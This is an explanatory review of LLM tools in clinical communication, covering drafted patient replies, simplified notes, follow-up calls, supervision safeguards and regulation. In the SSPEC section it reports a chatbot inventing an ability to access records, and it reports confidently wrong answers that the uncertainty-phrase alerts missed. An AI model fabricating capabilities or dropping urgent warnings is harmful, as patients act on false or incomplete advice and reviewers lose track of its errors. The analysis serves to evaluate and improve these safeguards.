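The prompts in Google's trial show how hard it is to keep support neutral. They included a rule against recommending treatment, and Tan and colleagues describe the chatbot's role as empowering patients. But one step included an instruction to encourage users to ask their doctor about alternatives, such as trying lifestyle changes before medication or having a less invasive test first.

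These are good questions, and many patients are too shy to ask them. But both examples point towards less treatment. If Joan has heart failure and has already stopped her water tablets, a suggestion to ask about lifestyle changes first could strengthen a preference that is bad for her, even though the chatbot would have given no advice and said nothing false. A neutral version would also prompt her to ask what could happen if she delays treatment.

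The doctors who reviewed the conversations rated the suggested topics as safe only if they were unlikely to distress the patient or distort the doctor's judgement. The doctors did not rate whether the chatbot had changed what the patient wanted, which a transcript may not show.

Among participants who found the P&P Care chatbot more useful than their usual care, about 68% valued its initial diagnoses and about half valued its help in communicating with doctors. Many people will therefore use a preparation tool to find out what is wrong with them. Once a chatbot has named an illness, that diagnosis may influence which questions patients think are worth asking, even if the chatbot leaves every later choice to them.

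Researchers could test for steering by randomly varying the order in which a chatbot presents the options, or by switching between "17 in 100 die" and "83 in 100 survive", and counting how often patients choose differently. Gillani and Baig used a similar method on the models and found that a doctor's place on a list affected the recommendation. A good result would be that patients make the same choice when only the wording changes, and that the choice matches what they said mattered to them before the conversation. Researchers cannot judge this from the share of patients who agree to the operation, because a chatbot could raise that share by informing people well or by frightening them.

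## Patient messages, instructions and follow-up calls

Patients also write to the clinic between appointments. *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* (Olsen, 2026) reports that patient-written messages rose 153% between 2020 and 2025. Office visits rose too, so the messages have probably added to clinicians' work rather than replaced part of it.

Epic, which makes health record software for many US hospitals, responded with a feature that drafts replies to patient messages. It announced a pilot in April 2023, and many health systems have since introduced the feature, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*.

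### From the message to the reply

When a message arrives, the software gives the model the patient's text and parts of the health record. *Research through Evaluation for Large Language Model in Patient-Clinician Communications* describes a version at the Mayo Clinic that can use the patient's medical and family history, lab results, diagnosis, treatment plan and clinical notes. The model drafts a reply, which appears in the clinician's inbox. At a New York health system, clinicians could start from the draft, write a reply from scratch or use their usual reply screen, according to NYU's *New research reveals uptake of AI-powered messaging in healthcare settings*. The patient sees the reply only after a clinician sends it, and that clinician is normally the only person who reviews it.

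Clinicians don't use most AI-drafted replies to patient messages. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers three early US pilots in which clinicians used 12% to 20% of drafts. In one pilot, they sent only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. Later results are similar. In the New York study, *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used 19.4% of drafts. Arnett reports in the trade magazine *24×7* that clinicians at Stanford Medicine Children's Health used drafts for about 13% of messages in paediatrics and 18% in obstetrics.

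Some hospitals report much higher use, partly because they count it differently. In *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, clinicians at a hospital that works in a language other than English started from the draft in 58% of cases, but only 43% kept more than a tenth of its text.

In New York the model drafted a reply to every message, although 80% of messages never received a reply. Clinicians therefore had drafts for messages they did not intend to answer. Physicians preferred short drafts, while support staff preferred more empathetic ones.

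### Whether drafts save time

A hospital can measure how long clinicians spend on a reply or how long the patient waits for it (turnaround). Turnaround can fall even if each reply takes more work. In one pilot in the table, from the 2026 review *Beyond accuracy and time saved*, clinicians and support staff used 38% of drafts.

| Study | Effect on time |
|---|---|
| Randomized study from 2024, in Hu and colleagues | Longer reading, no faster writing, longer replies |
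| New York, 2025 | Turnaround 6.76% shorter, slightly more steps in the inbox |
| Hospital working in another language, 2025 | Faster writing, longer reading, no overall saving |
| Pilot with 38% use | 13 seconds saved on average: 23 for support staff, 3 for clinicians |

The largest study comes from Columbia University Irving Medical Center in New York, which introduced Epic's tool in December 2024. *AI Portal Replies Do Not Always Save Time* (Yesil, 2026) summarises the results, which cover 983,154 first replies by 1,542 clinicians. Overall turnaround was 8.6% longer after the rollout, but 29.5% shorter when a clinician used a draft. *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times* (Overton, 2026) appears to describe the same study, but its headline fits only the replies that used a draft.

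Neither figure measures the effect of the tool itself. Clinicians choose which drafts to use, and may use them mostly for simple questions they would have answered quickly anyway. The 8.6% increase could be partly due to the growing number of messages. Yesil attributes it to extra checking, which is plausible, but the study was observational and covered a single site.

The tool did not significantly change the overall share of replies that clinicians sent after hours. Using a draft lowered that share by 3.67 percentage points for questions about test results that arrived during the day, but raised it by 4.52 points for messages that arrived out of hours, perhaps because a draft makes it easier to answer from home. These results depended on how the researchers defined working hours.

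Clinicians often like the drafts even when they save no time. In a five-week pilot covered by both reviews, task load and work exhaustion fell, although reading and writing times did not. The paediatric clinicians at Stanford thought they saved about 1.2 minutes per message, but their burnout stayed the same. Drafts may help clinicians start difficult replies, but a hospital should not assume that they free up time for patients.

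### What clinicians have to change

Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, compared models' drafts with clinicians' own replies to the same messages. An automatic judge marked which sentences the clinician could keep, which they would have to delete and which they would have to add. Precision (*P*) is the share of the draft worth keeping, and recall (*R*) is the share of the clinician's reply that the draft already contains. The researchers combined the two:

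edit-F1 = 2 × *P* × *R* / (*P* + *R*)

The best models scored 0.25 to 0.26, which Seegmiller and colleagues interpret as a 25% to 26% reduction in editing.

That reading is too generous to the models, because the formula compares editing a draft with deleting every sentence of it and writing a new reply, when a clinician can just ignore the draft. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best commercial model, had a precision of 0.20 and a recall of 0.43. For every ten sentences a clinician wanted to send, its draft would supply about four, mixed with about 17 others. The clinician would write six sentences and delete 17, instead of writing ten on a blank page. Deleting a sentence is quick, but the clinician has to read it first, which fits the longer reading times that hospitals measured.

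Better models may not solve this, because clinicians disagree about what a good reply contains. When the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another clinician, it scored only 0.24, about the same as drafts from the best models.

The drafts also contained different kinds of content. The table shows the share of replies that included each kind.

| Content | Clinicians | Models with minimal instructions |
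|---|---|---|
| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% |
| Questions about medicines | 30% | 5% |
| Medical assessment | 34% | 89% |
| Plan for tests or treatment | 19% | 82% |
| What to do if a problem develops | 22% | 18% |

Like the chatbots in Hua and colleagues' tests, the models gave advice where clinicians would often have asked a question first. A prompt that described each kind of content raised the share of drafts with questions about symptoms to 26%, but the drafts still contained far more assessments and plans than clinicians' replies.

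*Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) describes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues of how physicians changed AI drafts. Messages that interpreted clinical information took the most time each, but scheduling corrections were so frequent that they took more time in total. A hospital might therefore save more time by connecting the model to its appointment system than by buying one with more medical knowledge.

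Hospitals can also try other models. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026), clinicians rated replies to 51 messages from cancer patients. They preferred drafts from two hospital-managed systems to Epic's and expected them to need less editing. The gap was widest for completeness and empathy. The comparison did not measure whether clinicians worked faster.

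### When a flawed draft reaches the patient

For *The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024), six cancer doctors assessed GPT-4's replies to 100 invented patient messages in 2023. In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the doctor thought the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death. These rates are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged or failed to convey how urgent the problem was, and few got the medical facts wrong.

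The doctors' editing is more relevant today. Their unaided replies averaged 34 words, the model's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also closer in content to the model's drafts than to the doctors' unaided replies. Agreement between doctors rose from 0.10 to 0.52 on a scale where 1 is perfect. This greater consistency may not be an improvement, because Chen and colleagues suspect that the doctors had adopted the model's assessment instead of using the model to express their own.

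*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) examines drafts that Stanford's system wrote for real patients in late 2024 and early 2025. A physician found at least one error in 57 of 100 drafts. The rate across all drafts is probably lower, because the team picked half of the sample from drafts that an automatic checker had flagged. The errors ranged from wrong clinical advice to a poor fit with the clinic's procedures, and clinicians may have corrected many of them before replying.

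The checker was another LLM. Given only the message, the draft and basic details from the record, it identified 30 of the 102 specific errors the physician had marked. When the team also gave it up to five past replies to similar messages, it identified 59. It also raised 75 false alarms. A clinic that relied on it would still miss many errors and would spend time on drafts with nothing wrong.

An omission can harm a patient even if every sentence in the draft is accurate. Suppose Joan Pryce's new tablet is dapagliflozin, which doctors prescribe for both heart failure and type 2 diabetes. If a patient is vomiting and not eating, this drug can cause ketoacidosis even when blood sugar is close to normal. Joan writes, "Stomach bug since yesterday, can't keep food down. Sugar is 160, is that OK?" The model drafts a four-sentence reply that leaves out the warning shown in the last row.

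| Reply | Accurate? | What Joan may conclude |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm sorry you're feeling so unwell." | Nothing to check | Her doctor has read the message |
| "160 is a little high, which is common during an illness." | Yes | Her diabetes is under control |
| "Rest and take small sips of fluid." | Yes | She can deal with this at home |
| "Message us if you're no better in three days." | Reasonable for most stomach bugs | She can safely wait three days |
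| *Missing:* "Stop dapagliflozin for now and come in today for a ketone test. If you get stomach pain or more breathless, go to the emergency department, even if your sugar looks normal." | | She keeps taking the tablet |

The next day Joan is breathing fast because acid is building up in her blood. She has been short of breath for weeks, so she assumes her heart is the cause and waits.

Joan's doctor could easily have approved the draft. It answers her question, contains nothing false and tells her when to get back in touch. To notice the problem, the doctor would have to remember the new prescription or open her medication list, and Joan's message gives no reason to do so. Asking Joan about her medicines might have revealed the danger, but models with minimal instructions rarely did this.

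### Discharge notes and test results in plain language

Joan might have stopped the tablet herself if the instructions she took home had included the warning. Hospital notes are hard for many patients to read. The American Medical Association recommends writing notes for patients at or below a sixth-grade reading level, and the US National Institutes of Health recommends seventh to eighth grade, according to *Improving Large Language Models' Summarization Accuracy by Adding Highlights to Discharge Notes*.

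To produce a plain version of a note, the hospital gives a model the note and instructions about the reader. The model replaces technical terms, expands abbreviations and often adds explanations. A clinician can then compare the plain version with the original before the patient sees it, as in Hasani and colleagues' trials in Dresden. An assistant inside the patient portal, like the one Tai-Seale and colleagues tested, explains results directly to the patient, so nobody checks each answer first.

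Rewriting by an LLM usually makes the text easier to read. Arnett describes a controlled trial, published in *Radiology* in 2025, in which an LLM simplified scan reports for people with cancer. Median reading time fell from seven minutes to two, and patients reported understanding the reports better. Radiologists found factual errors in 6% of the simplified reports and clinically relevant omissions in 7%. *Large Language Models in Radiologist–Patient Communication*, a 2026 review of 28 studies of such summaries, also found the summaries clearer to patients, but the amount of correction they needed varied.

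Patients' ratings of how well they understand a report cannot show whether anything was left out. A report that omits a suspicious spot on the lung is shorter and less confusing, so the patient may rate it as clearer. Felix Busch, one of the trial's researchers, told Arnett that omissions worry him more than hallucinations because the remaining text still reads well. *For the record*, a review of AI-drafted visit notes, similarly points out that reviewers may find omissions especially hard to spot.

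Added material can also introduce errors. In *What's Going On With Me*, GPT-4 turned discharge letters into letters for patients. Of the 860 sentences it produced, 31 (3.6%) were medically wrong. If errors occurred independently at this rate, a 20-sentence letter would have a 52% chance of containing at least one (1 − 0.964²⁰).

GPT-4 had added the information in about a quarter of the sentences, rather than taking it from the original letter. The additions may be part of the problem:

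| Condition | Sentences based on the original letter | Medically wrong sentences |
|---|---|---|
| High blood pressure | 83.1% | 2.5% |
| Diabetes | 70.1% | 3.7% |
| Diabetic kidney disease | 62.7% | 4.5% |

Three conditions are too few to prove a link, and kidney disease may simply be harder to explain. But a discharge letter written for another doctor often leaves out what the patient should do at home, so banning additions would leave some patients without those instructions.

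How much of a note gets lost may depend on whether the model receives it all at once or one section at a time. *Evaluation of a large language model to simplify discharge summaries* tested both methods with GPT-4o on 20 summaries from heart patients. Medical experts then judged whether the results were correct, complete and harmless.

| Share of ratings that agreed | Whole summary at once | One section at a time |
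|---|---|---|
| Correct | 85% | 80% |
| Complete | 78% | 92% |
| Harmless | 83% | 88% |
| Comprehensible for patients | 88% | 97% |

Working section by section probably makes it harder for the model to skip a topic altogether, but it did not make the text more accurate. With only 20 summaries, some of these differences may be due to chance. In 12% to 17% of ratings, the experts did not agree that the text was harmless, so a hospital would still need someone to check each summary.

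Checking drafts takes time, and staff differ in how much checking they will accept. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, clinicians reviewed letters explaining a cancer team's recommendations. They rated most drafts as needing little or moderate editing, but those who would not recommend the drafts to colleagues outnumbered those who would.

### Follow-up calls and long-term conditions

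A week after Joan's visit, a voice agent, which is a program that holds spoken conversations, calls to check on her. Software turns her speech into text, an LLM produces the reply, and other software reads it aloud. The program first confirms that it is speaking to the right person, then asks about her tablets, her ankles and any other changes. If an answer meets a condition set by the clinic, such as new swelling, the program passes the case to a nurse. It also saves a summary in her record. A text chat can follow the same steps.

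The open-ended question about other changes matters because a call limited to tablets and ankles would miss a stomach bug. Older automated systems can collect fixed answers but do little to combine them with other information about the patient. An LLM could in principle connect Joan's vomiting with her prescription, if it has access to the prescription.

Zhang, Huai and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Large Language Models in Chronic Disease Care*, reviewed 20 studies of LLMs for long-term conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure. They searched 12 databases in English and Chinese up to April 2026. The studies most often used LLMs to educate patients or support clinical decisions. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the evidence mainly supports the models' usefulness for education, decision support and self-management. Safeguards and links to the clinic's daily work were much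 less developed.

The review is therefore a better guide to whether a model can explain diabetes than to whether regular calls keep patients healthier. Zhang and colleagues did not calculate an average effect on blood pressure or any other outcome, because the studies differed too much to combine. They also found that many answers were too hard for patients to read. This is a particular problem in long-term care, where a patient may act on the advice for months without a clinician seeing it.

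A clinic that uses automated calls needs to know how many patients finish them, how many are referred to a nurse and how many of those referred needed help. Suppose a hospital calls 1,000 patients after discharge, and 50 of them are getting worse.

| | Getting worse | Not getting worse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finish the call, program alerts a nurse | 18 | 58 | 76 |
| Finish the call, no alert | 2 | 522 | 524 |
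| Do not finish the call | 30 | 370 | 400 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

Among patients who finish the call, the program has a sensitivity of 90% (18 of 20). But the hospital finds only 18 of the 50 patients who are getting worse, or 36%, because the sickest people in this example are the least likely to stay on the phone. Improving the model's questions could identify at most two more of these patients. Having a nurse phone the 400 people who did not finish could identify up to 30 more, but those calls would take up much of the time the program was supposed to save.

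The alerts create work too. Nurses would follow up 76 patients, of whom 58 are fine.

Health outcomes need similarly careful measurement. If a clinic calls patients because their last blood pressure reading was high, many will have a lower one next time even without a call, since readings vary from day to day. A randomized comparison group would show how much of the fall would have happened anyway. The clinic should also check whether blood pressure actually fell, because a call may only prompt patients to report readings they would not otherwise have reported. For cancer screening, the useful figure is the number of completed tests among everyone on the call list, since patients can agree to a test on the phone and never have it.

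## Supervision, escalation and limits on what the model may do

An automated call helps a patient only if the program notices that something is wrong and a person responds in time. Clinics therefore add safeguards that act before any patient uses the tool, during the conversation or afterwards. Early safeguards can prevent harm, but only from problems their designers anticipated. Later ones can respond to what the patient and the model actually wrote, though the patient may already have acted on the model's reply.

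### Before the first patient

The simplest safeguard is to exclude patients whom the tool might endanger. In the Boston study of AMIE, clinic staff had already judged that no participant needed emergency care. *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* reports that the researchers excluded mental health complaints because nobody had validated AMIE for them, even in simulations, and known pregnancies because of constraints set by the hospital's ethics board. The trial of SSPEC, the reception chatbot, excluded people with psychological disorders or drug abuse, and anyone who might have trouble communicating.

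A safety result covers only the patients who remain after exclusions. Nobody in the Boston study had to go to an emergency department, so the study could not test whether AMIE would send a real patient there in time. Exclusions are also hard to enforce. Two people reached the AMIE chat with an excluded problem because their records gave a different reason for the visit. A physician was watching in Boston, but a clinic without one would need the program to detect and escalate such cases.

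Developers also test a tool before release. AMIE's team revised its prompts using comments from clinicians and conversations with AI-simulated patients, while PreA's developers asked patients and staff to provoke bad answers. These steps probably remove many obvious faults, but neither team compared its tool with a version developed without them, so their effect on safety is unknown. Simulated patients were also a poor guide to real ones in Bean and colleagues' study.

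Another precaution is to freeze the version, keeping the exact model, system prompt and settings the clinic tested. Otherwise the vendor may replace the model, and the same prompt can produce different answers on a newer one. PreA ran on one fixed version of GPT-4o mini. But a frozen tool keeps its known faults and misses improvements, and the vendor may eventually withdraw the old model. Before updating, a clinic could run the same test cases on both versions and have a clinician read every answer that changed.

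### Narrow tasks and danger signs

A model with a narrow task has fewer ways to cause harm. Hippocratic AI, a US company, gives its voice agents only low-risk tasks that involve no diagnosis, and designs them to hand over to nurses. But a patient who calls to change an appointment may mention chest pain, so even a booking program has to detect danger signs.

Included Health, a US virtual-care company, built an assistant on GPT-4 and offered it to half of its patients from June to August 2025. The company's *A peer-reviewed blueprint for safe, AI-led clinical guidance* summarises the results, which also appeared in *NEJM Catalyst*. The team began with failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method that involves listing the ways a process could go wrong, estimating how likely and serious each failure is, and dealing with the worst first. For Joan Pryce's stomach bug, one entry might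 be "patient taking dapagliflozin reports vomiting, and the assistant advises rest". The safeguard would be to check her medicines before giving any advice.

A risk classifier, which the company trained on 200 earlier chats, labelled patients' questions as standard, high-risk or emergency. For seven weeks, physicians, nurses and a pharmacist read all the assistant's clinical conversations daily.

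| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Answers that reviewers judged accurate | 96% |
| Questions classified and routed appropriately | 80% |
| High-risk cases that did not trigger the safeguard | 1.7% |
| Fall in standard questions sent straight to staff | 65% |

The company says the assistant still gave accurate guidance in the high-risk cases the safeguard missed. If those misses were so rare, the classifier's mistakes probably consisted mostly of treating routine questions too cautiously. But the summary does not give the direction of the mistakes or the number of conversations, and the company ran the evaluation itself. The small training set is another concern. If one chat in 500 involved a particular emergency, a random set of 200 chats would have a 67% chance of containing no example of it (0.998²⁰⁰).

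### How SSPEC passes a case to a nurse

SSPEC's alert system flagged answers containing phrases that it treated as signs of uncertainty. The supplement to *Outpatient reception via collaboration between nurses and a large language model* lists these phrases, including "I'm not sure" and "I'm a language model". A nurse reviewed and changed each flagged answer. For example, SSPEC told a patient who wanted a vaccination that it was an AI language model and "not an actual hospital". A nurse could replace this with advice to try a community hospital.

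The published percentages and confidence intervals imply the following counts for the 1,080 patients in the chatbot group.

| | Should have raised an alert | Should not have | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 34 | 2 | 36 |
| No alert | 6 | 1,038 | 1,044 |
| Total | 40 | 1,040 | 1,080 |

The alerts had a positive predictive value of 94% and a sensitivity of 85%, though the sensitivity is uncertain (95% confidence interval 70% to 94%) because only 40 cases should have raised an alert. Nurses had to check only one case in 30, so this form of supervision takes very little of their time.

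A bigger problem is that a confident wrong answer contains none of the listed phrases. SSPEC used none of them when it advised taking a wheezing child to paediatrics, or when it directed a patient to Building 1 who was already there. Another patient asked whether they could eat the day before a gastroscopy (a camera examination of the stomach). SSPEC offered to "pull up your medical record" and then quoted the doctor's instructions. The trial protocol mentions no connection to patient records, so the model probably invented this. The supplement presents the exchange as an example of efficiency, because the nurse had to ask for the paperwork.

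The accuracy ratings also suggest that the alerts missed many poor answers, so the 85% sensitivity does not mean that the system caught 85% of all mistakes. Given the published average and spread, more than 50 of the 1,080 patients must have received answers that scored below 4 out of 5 ("mostly correct"), even after nurses had changed the flagged ones. Nurses working alone did no better, with more than 80 by the same calculation.

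Better models may not fix this. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, describe language models as overconfident, with stated uncertainty that poorly matches their real error rate. The phrases that trigger alerts are also specific to one model. One is a statement that the training data end in January 2022, which a newer model would not write. A hospital that updated the model but kept the old list could lose many of its alerts without noticing.

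### A physician watching every AMIE chat

The Boston researchers used much closer supervision. Each patient joined a video call from home and shared the screen on which the chat took place. One of seven specially trained internal medicine physicians watched with camera and microphone off. The physician had to stop the chat in any of four situations:

- there was an immediate risk that the patient would harm themselves or someone else;
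- the chat was causing the patient significant distress;
- the physician saw a potential for clinical harm;
- the patient asked to stop.

After the chat, the physician stayed on the call to address the patient's concerns and correct any errors AMIE had made. A patient would leave with a false impression only if the physician had missed the error too. After the first ten patients, the team paused recruitment until hospital staff had read all the transcripts and checked that the supervision worked, then resumed with the same protocol.

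The physicians did not stop any of the 100 completed chats, but they stepped in three times according to the preprint and up to six times according to Live Well News's account of the *Lancet* paper. Both counts include one false statement by AMIE, so they differ in how often physicians added information. The preprint describes two such additions. In one, the physician asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. In the other, the physician explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The published paper seems to count three more such chats, perhaps because it includes smaller clarifications from the debrief.

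The higher count is better for planning a service because it includes more of what physicians thought patients needed to hear. Six in 100 is a low rate (95% confidence interval about 2% to 13%), but both additions in the preprint concerned emergencies, where omissions can do the most harm.

The number of safety stops depends on how physicians applied the third criterion. A physician who asks a question to rule out an emergency has arguably seen a potential for clinical harm and dealt with it without ending the chat. The absence of safety stops therefore shows that physicians never needed their strongest measure, ending the chat, but not that the chats would have been safe without physicians. Even the true rate of stops could be as high as 3%, by the rule of three.

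Patients also knew that someone was watching, which may have made them more careful. The researchers suspect this discouraged them from challenging AMIE with claims they had found online. Such challenges can make a model's answers worse.

### The model changed halfway through

After 50 chats, AMIE had become slow because the research system lacked computing power. The team switched AMIE's base model from Gemini 2.5 Pro to the smaller, faster Gemini 2.5 Flash, expecting minimal loss of quality.

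The safety record therefore covers two models, with about 50 chats each. With no stops in 50 chats, the upper limit on the stop rate for each model is about 6%, twice the limit for the whole study. So few chats would also be unlikely to reveal a difference between the models. If physicians had needed to correct 2% of chats with the first model and 6% with the second, we would expect one correction and three, a difference that could easily be chance. The ten-patient pause came before the switch, so it was a check on only the first model, and the preprint does not describe a second pause.

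The change of base model was understandable in a feasibility study, and the physicians watching the conversations protected patients throughout. A hospital running the tool without them should treat a new base model as a new tool and repeat at least part of the testing, including the pause.

### Approval before advice reaches the patient

Live supervision occupies a physician for the whole chat. Google has also developed g-AMIE (guardrailed AMIE), in which the physician gets involved only afterwards. The system takes the history but may not give individual medical advice. According to Google Research's *Enabling physician-centered oversight for AMIE*, it then prepares a summary, a proposed list of diagnoses and a management plan. A primary care physician reviews these before the patient receives any advice, and remains accountable for the patient's care. Physicians already supervise nurse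 practitioners and physician assistants in much the same way.

If Joan asked g-AMIE whether her heart was failing, it should tell her that a doctor will answer, and then ask her how she sleeps. This design would have spared the Boston patient who became anxious after AMIE listed cancer as a possibility. It also lets the physician review several cases in one sitting. But the delay before review could be dangerous if a patient describes an emergency in the chat, so the design still needs a separate alert that reaches someone immediately.

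In simulated consultations, g-AMIE gave the supervising physician better histories, diagnoses and plans than nurse practitioners, physician assistants and primary care doctors did. The people playing patients were not ill, so the experiment provides little evidence about missed emergencies or about how carefully a physician would read a summary after reading dozens that day.

Two chatbots already in use with patients are supervised differently. A physician has to rate each reply from Mo, run by the health company Alan, within 15 minutes. If patients can read the reply immediately, they may act on it before it is rated. Staff monitor all responses from Therabot, a mental health chatbot, and contact the patient if one is inappropriate or raises a safety concern.

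### Reviewers make mistakes too

Every form of review depends on the reviewer noticing the model's errors. If the model makes a dangerous error in a share *e* of its answers, and the reviewer misses a share *m* of those errors, then *e* × *m* of the answers reach patients uncorrected. If *e* is 2%, a reviewer who misses one error in ten leaves a dangerous error in 0.2% of answers, while one who trusts the model and misses six in ten leaves one in 1.2%. The published results on AMIE and on Included Health's assistant do not include *m*, so they cannot show how much the reviewers protected patients.

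Two studies give good reason to think that *m* can be high. *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence* (Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues, 2026) found that most physicians who made harmful decisions on an AI system's misleading advice had noticed nothing unusual about it, and that experience gave no clear protection. Parikh and colleagues' trial-screening study found that staff did worse with AI where the model was badly wrong. PreA's developers looked for copied notes and found no sign of them, but a doctor can adopt a wrong diagnosis without copying the text.

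Reviewers also make mistakes. *Your errors and the chatbot's errors stack up* (Seugling, 2026), a newsletter for clinicians, describes a paper in *JAMA Internal Medicine* which argues that the reasoning errors of clinicians and chatbots add up instead of cancelling out. For example, a doctor who has already decided that a patient is anxious might describe her that way to a chatbot and then take its agreement as a second opinion.

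Showing reviewers the model's reasoning may not help much. AMIE's developers kept it from the clinic's doctors because it was too long to read before a visit. They also doubt that showing it would improve diagnosis, since AMIE's growing confidence did not indicate whether it was right. A more direct approach would be to slip summaries with known errors into a training session and count how many errors each reviewer finds, which would give the clinic its own estimate of *m*.

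Doctors at the Boston clinic did not read AMIE's material for about a quarter of the visits they reported on, so a safety plan that relied on their review would have failed in those visits.

### What each check costs

The table estimates the staff time for 1,000 conversations. The minutes are assumptions, and the number of alerts follows SSPEC's rate.

| Safeguard | Conversations checked | Minutes each | Staff hours | Tested on |
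|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physician watches live | 1,000 | 20 | 333 | 100 real chats in Boston |
| Physician approves advice afterwards | 1,000 | 5 | 83 | Simulated consultations |
| Clinician reads every chat daily | 1,000 | 3 | 50 | Seven weeks at one company |
| Nurse responds to alerts | 33 | 3 | 2 | 1,080 real patients |

Live supervision is impractical at scale because a physician who spends 20 minutes watching a chatbot take a history could have taken it herself. Many patients also needed help setting up the shared screen. The researchers call this supervision resource-intensive but a possible gold standard, which is reasonable for a first study. It is useful because it shows what goes wrong while someone can still intervene.

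Approving the model's work afterwards could work where a doctor would have to see the case anyway, because reading a good summary may take less time than collecting the history. It makes less sense at a reception desk, where a nurse could answer most questions faster than approve the model's answers. Reading every chat can also work for a few weeks after launch, but the time it takes grows with every new user.

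Alerts are the only check in the table that takes little staff time with thousands of patients, but they miss errors the model makes confidently. A clinic that relies on them should also audit a random sample of conversations that raised no alert. If 1% of these conversations contain a serious omission, a sample of 50 has a 39% chance of including one. A sample of 300 has a 95% chance, and reviewing it at five minutes per conversation would take 25 hours. An audit comes too late to help the patients in the sample, but it is the only way to learn how often the less time-consuming checks fail.

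Some safeguards, such as having a model reason step by step before answering, need no staff time. Kim and colleagues tested 11 models and found that this significantly reduced hallucinations in 86% of comparisons. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy rose from 87.6% to over 97%. Most of the remaining errors came from faulty reasoning about causes or the order of events, like AMIE's mistake about the operation. Few came from missing knowledge, so looking up more medical facts would not prevent most of them. Choosing a specialised medical model might not help either, as those in the study hallucinated more often than general ones. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates are out of date.

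### Protecting what patients tell the program

No one can review or audit the conversations unless the clinic keeps a record of them. No record was kept for the test-result assistant that Tai-Seale and colleagues studied. But stored conversations can leak, and they may contain things the patient has told no one else.

In the AMIE study, the hospital first kept the transcripts in its own secure storage. A staff member removed identifying details by hand, following Safe Harbor, a US standard that lists what to delete, such as names, dates and phone numbers. A second person checked the result before the transcripts went to Google. In the SSPEC trial, a separate team replaced names, addresses and numbers with neutral labels before the researchers received the conversations. The trial protocol allowed the study data to be kept for ten years.

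Checking transcripts for names by hand is practical for 100 but not for thousands a week. At that volume, a hospital would have to rely on software and measure how many names it misses. Removing names may not be enough, because a patient who describes an unusual accident reported in the local newspaper is still easy to identify.

Patients also volunteer information the program cannot use. One SSPEC user, about to go to the toilet, gave the chatbot a name and phone number and asked it to call when it was time to see the doctor, but SSPEC couldn't make phone calls. A short notice at the start about what the program can do and what not to tell it would avoid collecting some of this information. AMIE's users asked for clearer information about where their data went.

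De-identification protects only the stored copy. While the patient is typing, privacy depends on where the model runs and what the vendor may do with the text. A hospital can limit the vendor's use of the text by contract or by running the model on its own computers, and privacy law sets further limits. Consumer chatbots have their own rules, which can change. Seugling reports that OpenAI can now use ChatGPT conversations involving a patient's connected health records for training unless the patient switches this off. If Joan pastes her referral report into ChatGPT to have it explained, the hospital's protections don't cover that copy.

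## Laws on approval, disclosure and responsibility

Before deploying a patient-facing chatbot, a clinic has to know whether the tool is a medical device, what the clinic must tell patients, and who is responsible for errors. The answers differ between countries and can change when a developer adds one function, such as suggesting a diagnosis.

### When a chatbot is a medical device

In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. Federal law excludes administrative software, such as appointment booking. Since 2016 it has also excluded some software that supports clinical decisions. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), guidance issued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for this second exemption:

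- the software does not analyse medical images or signals, such as a heart tracing;
- it displays or analyses medical information;
- it supports a health professional's decision without dictating it;
- it lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

The last two conditions exclude tools that advise patients from the exemption. Congress wrote it for software whose user is trained to check the advice, and most patients can't check it. The FDA therefore treats software that makes recommendations to patients or caregivers as a device. The agency's guidance is not binding, but the statute itself uses the words "health care professional".

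The FDA has chosen not to enforce its device requirements for some low-risk functions. These include software that turns a checklist of common symptoms into possible conditions, and questionnaires that suggest a suitable type of health facility. A simple routing chatbot might fit that description. An LLM is harder to classify, because a patient can ask it anything and its answers can go well beyond a checklist.

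The table applies these rules to four versions of Joan Pryce's pre-visit chatbot. The classifications are likely readings of the rules, not official decisions.

| What the chatbot does | US | EU |
|---|---|---|
| Asks questions and gives the doctor a summary | Probably not a device | Possibly not a device, if it only collects and passes on information |
| Also suggests diagnoses, which only the doctor sees | Not a device if it meets all four conditions | Device, class IIa or higher |
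| Shows the diagnoses to Joan | Device, though the FDA may not enforce its rules for a simple list | Device, class IIa or higher |
| Alerts a nurse to a possible heart attack | Device | Device, probably in a higher class |

In the second version, the diagnoses alone do not make the chatbot a device in the US. The FDA's examples of software that is not a device include software that suggests possible diagnoses from symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values for a professional to review. For an LLM, the fourth condition is probably the hardest to meet. The agency recommends a plain description of how the developer built and tested the software, and a warning when patient information is missing.

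That condition concerns what the software enables doctors to do. A tool like PreA could therefore qualify for the US exemption by explaining its suggestions well, even if doctors only glanced at its reports, as they seem to have done in the trial.

The fourth version shows how adding an emergency alert can bring a chatbot under regulation that would not otherwise apply. The FDA classes software as a device if it detects a life-threatening condition, such as a stroke, and alerts a professional, because the professional has too little time for an independent review. This is a reason to test the alert properly, but it could also tempt a developer to leave the alert out.

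### What the FDA has cleared, and what it is considering

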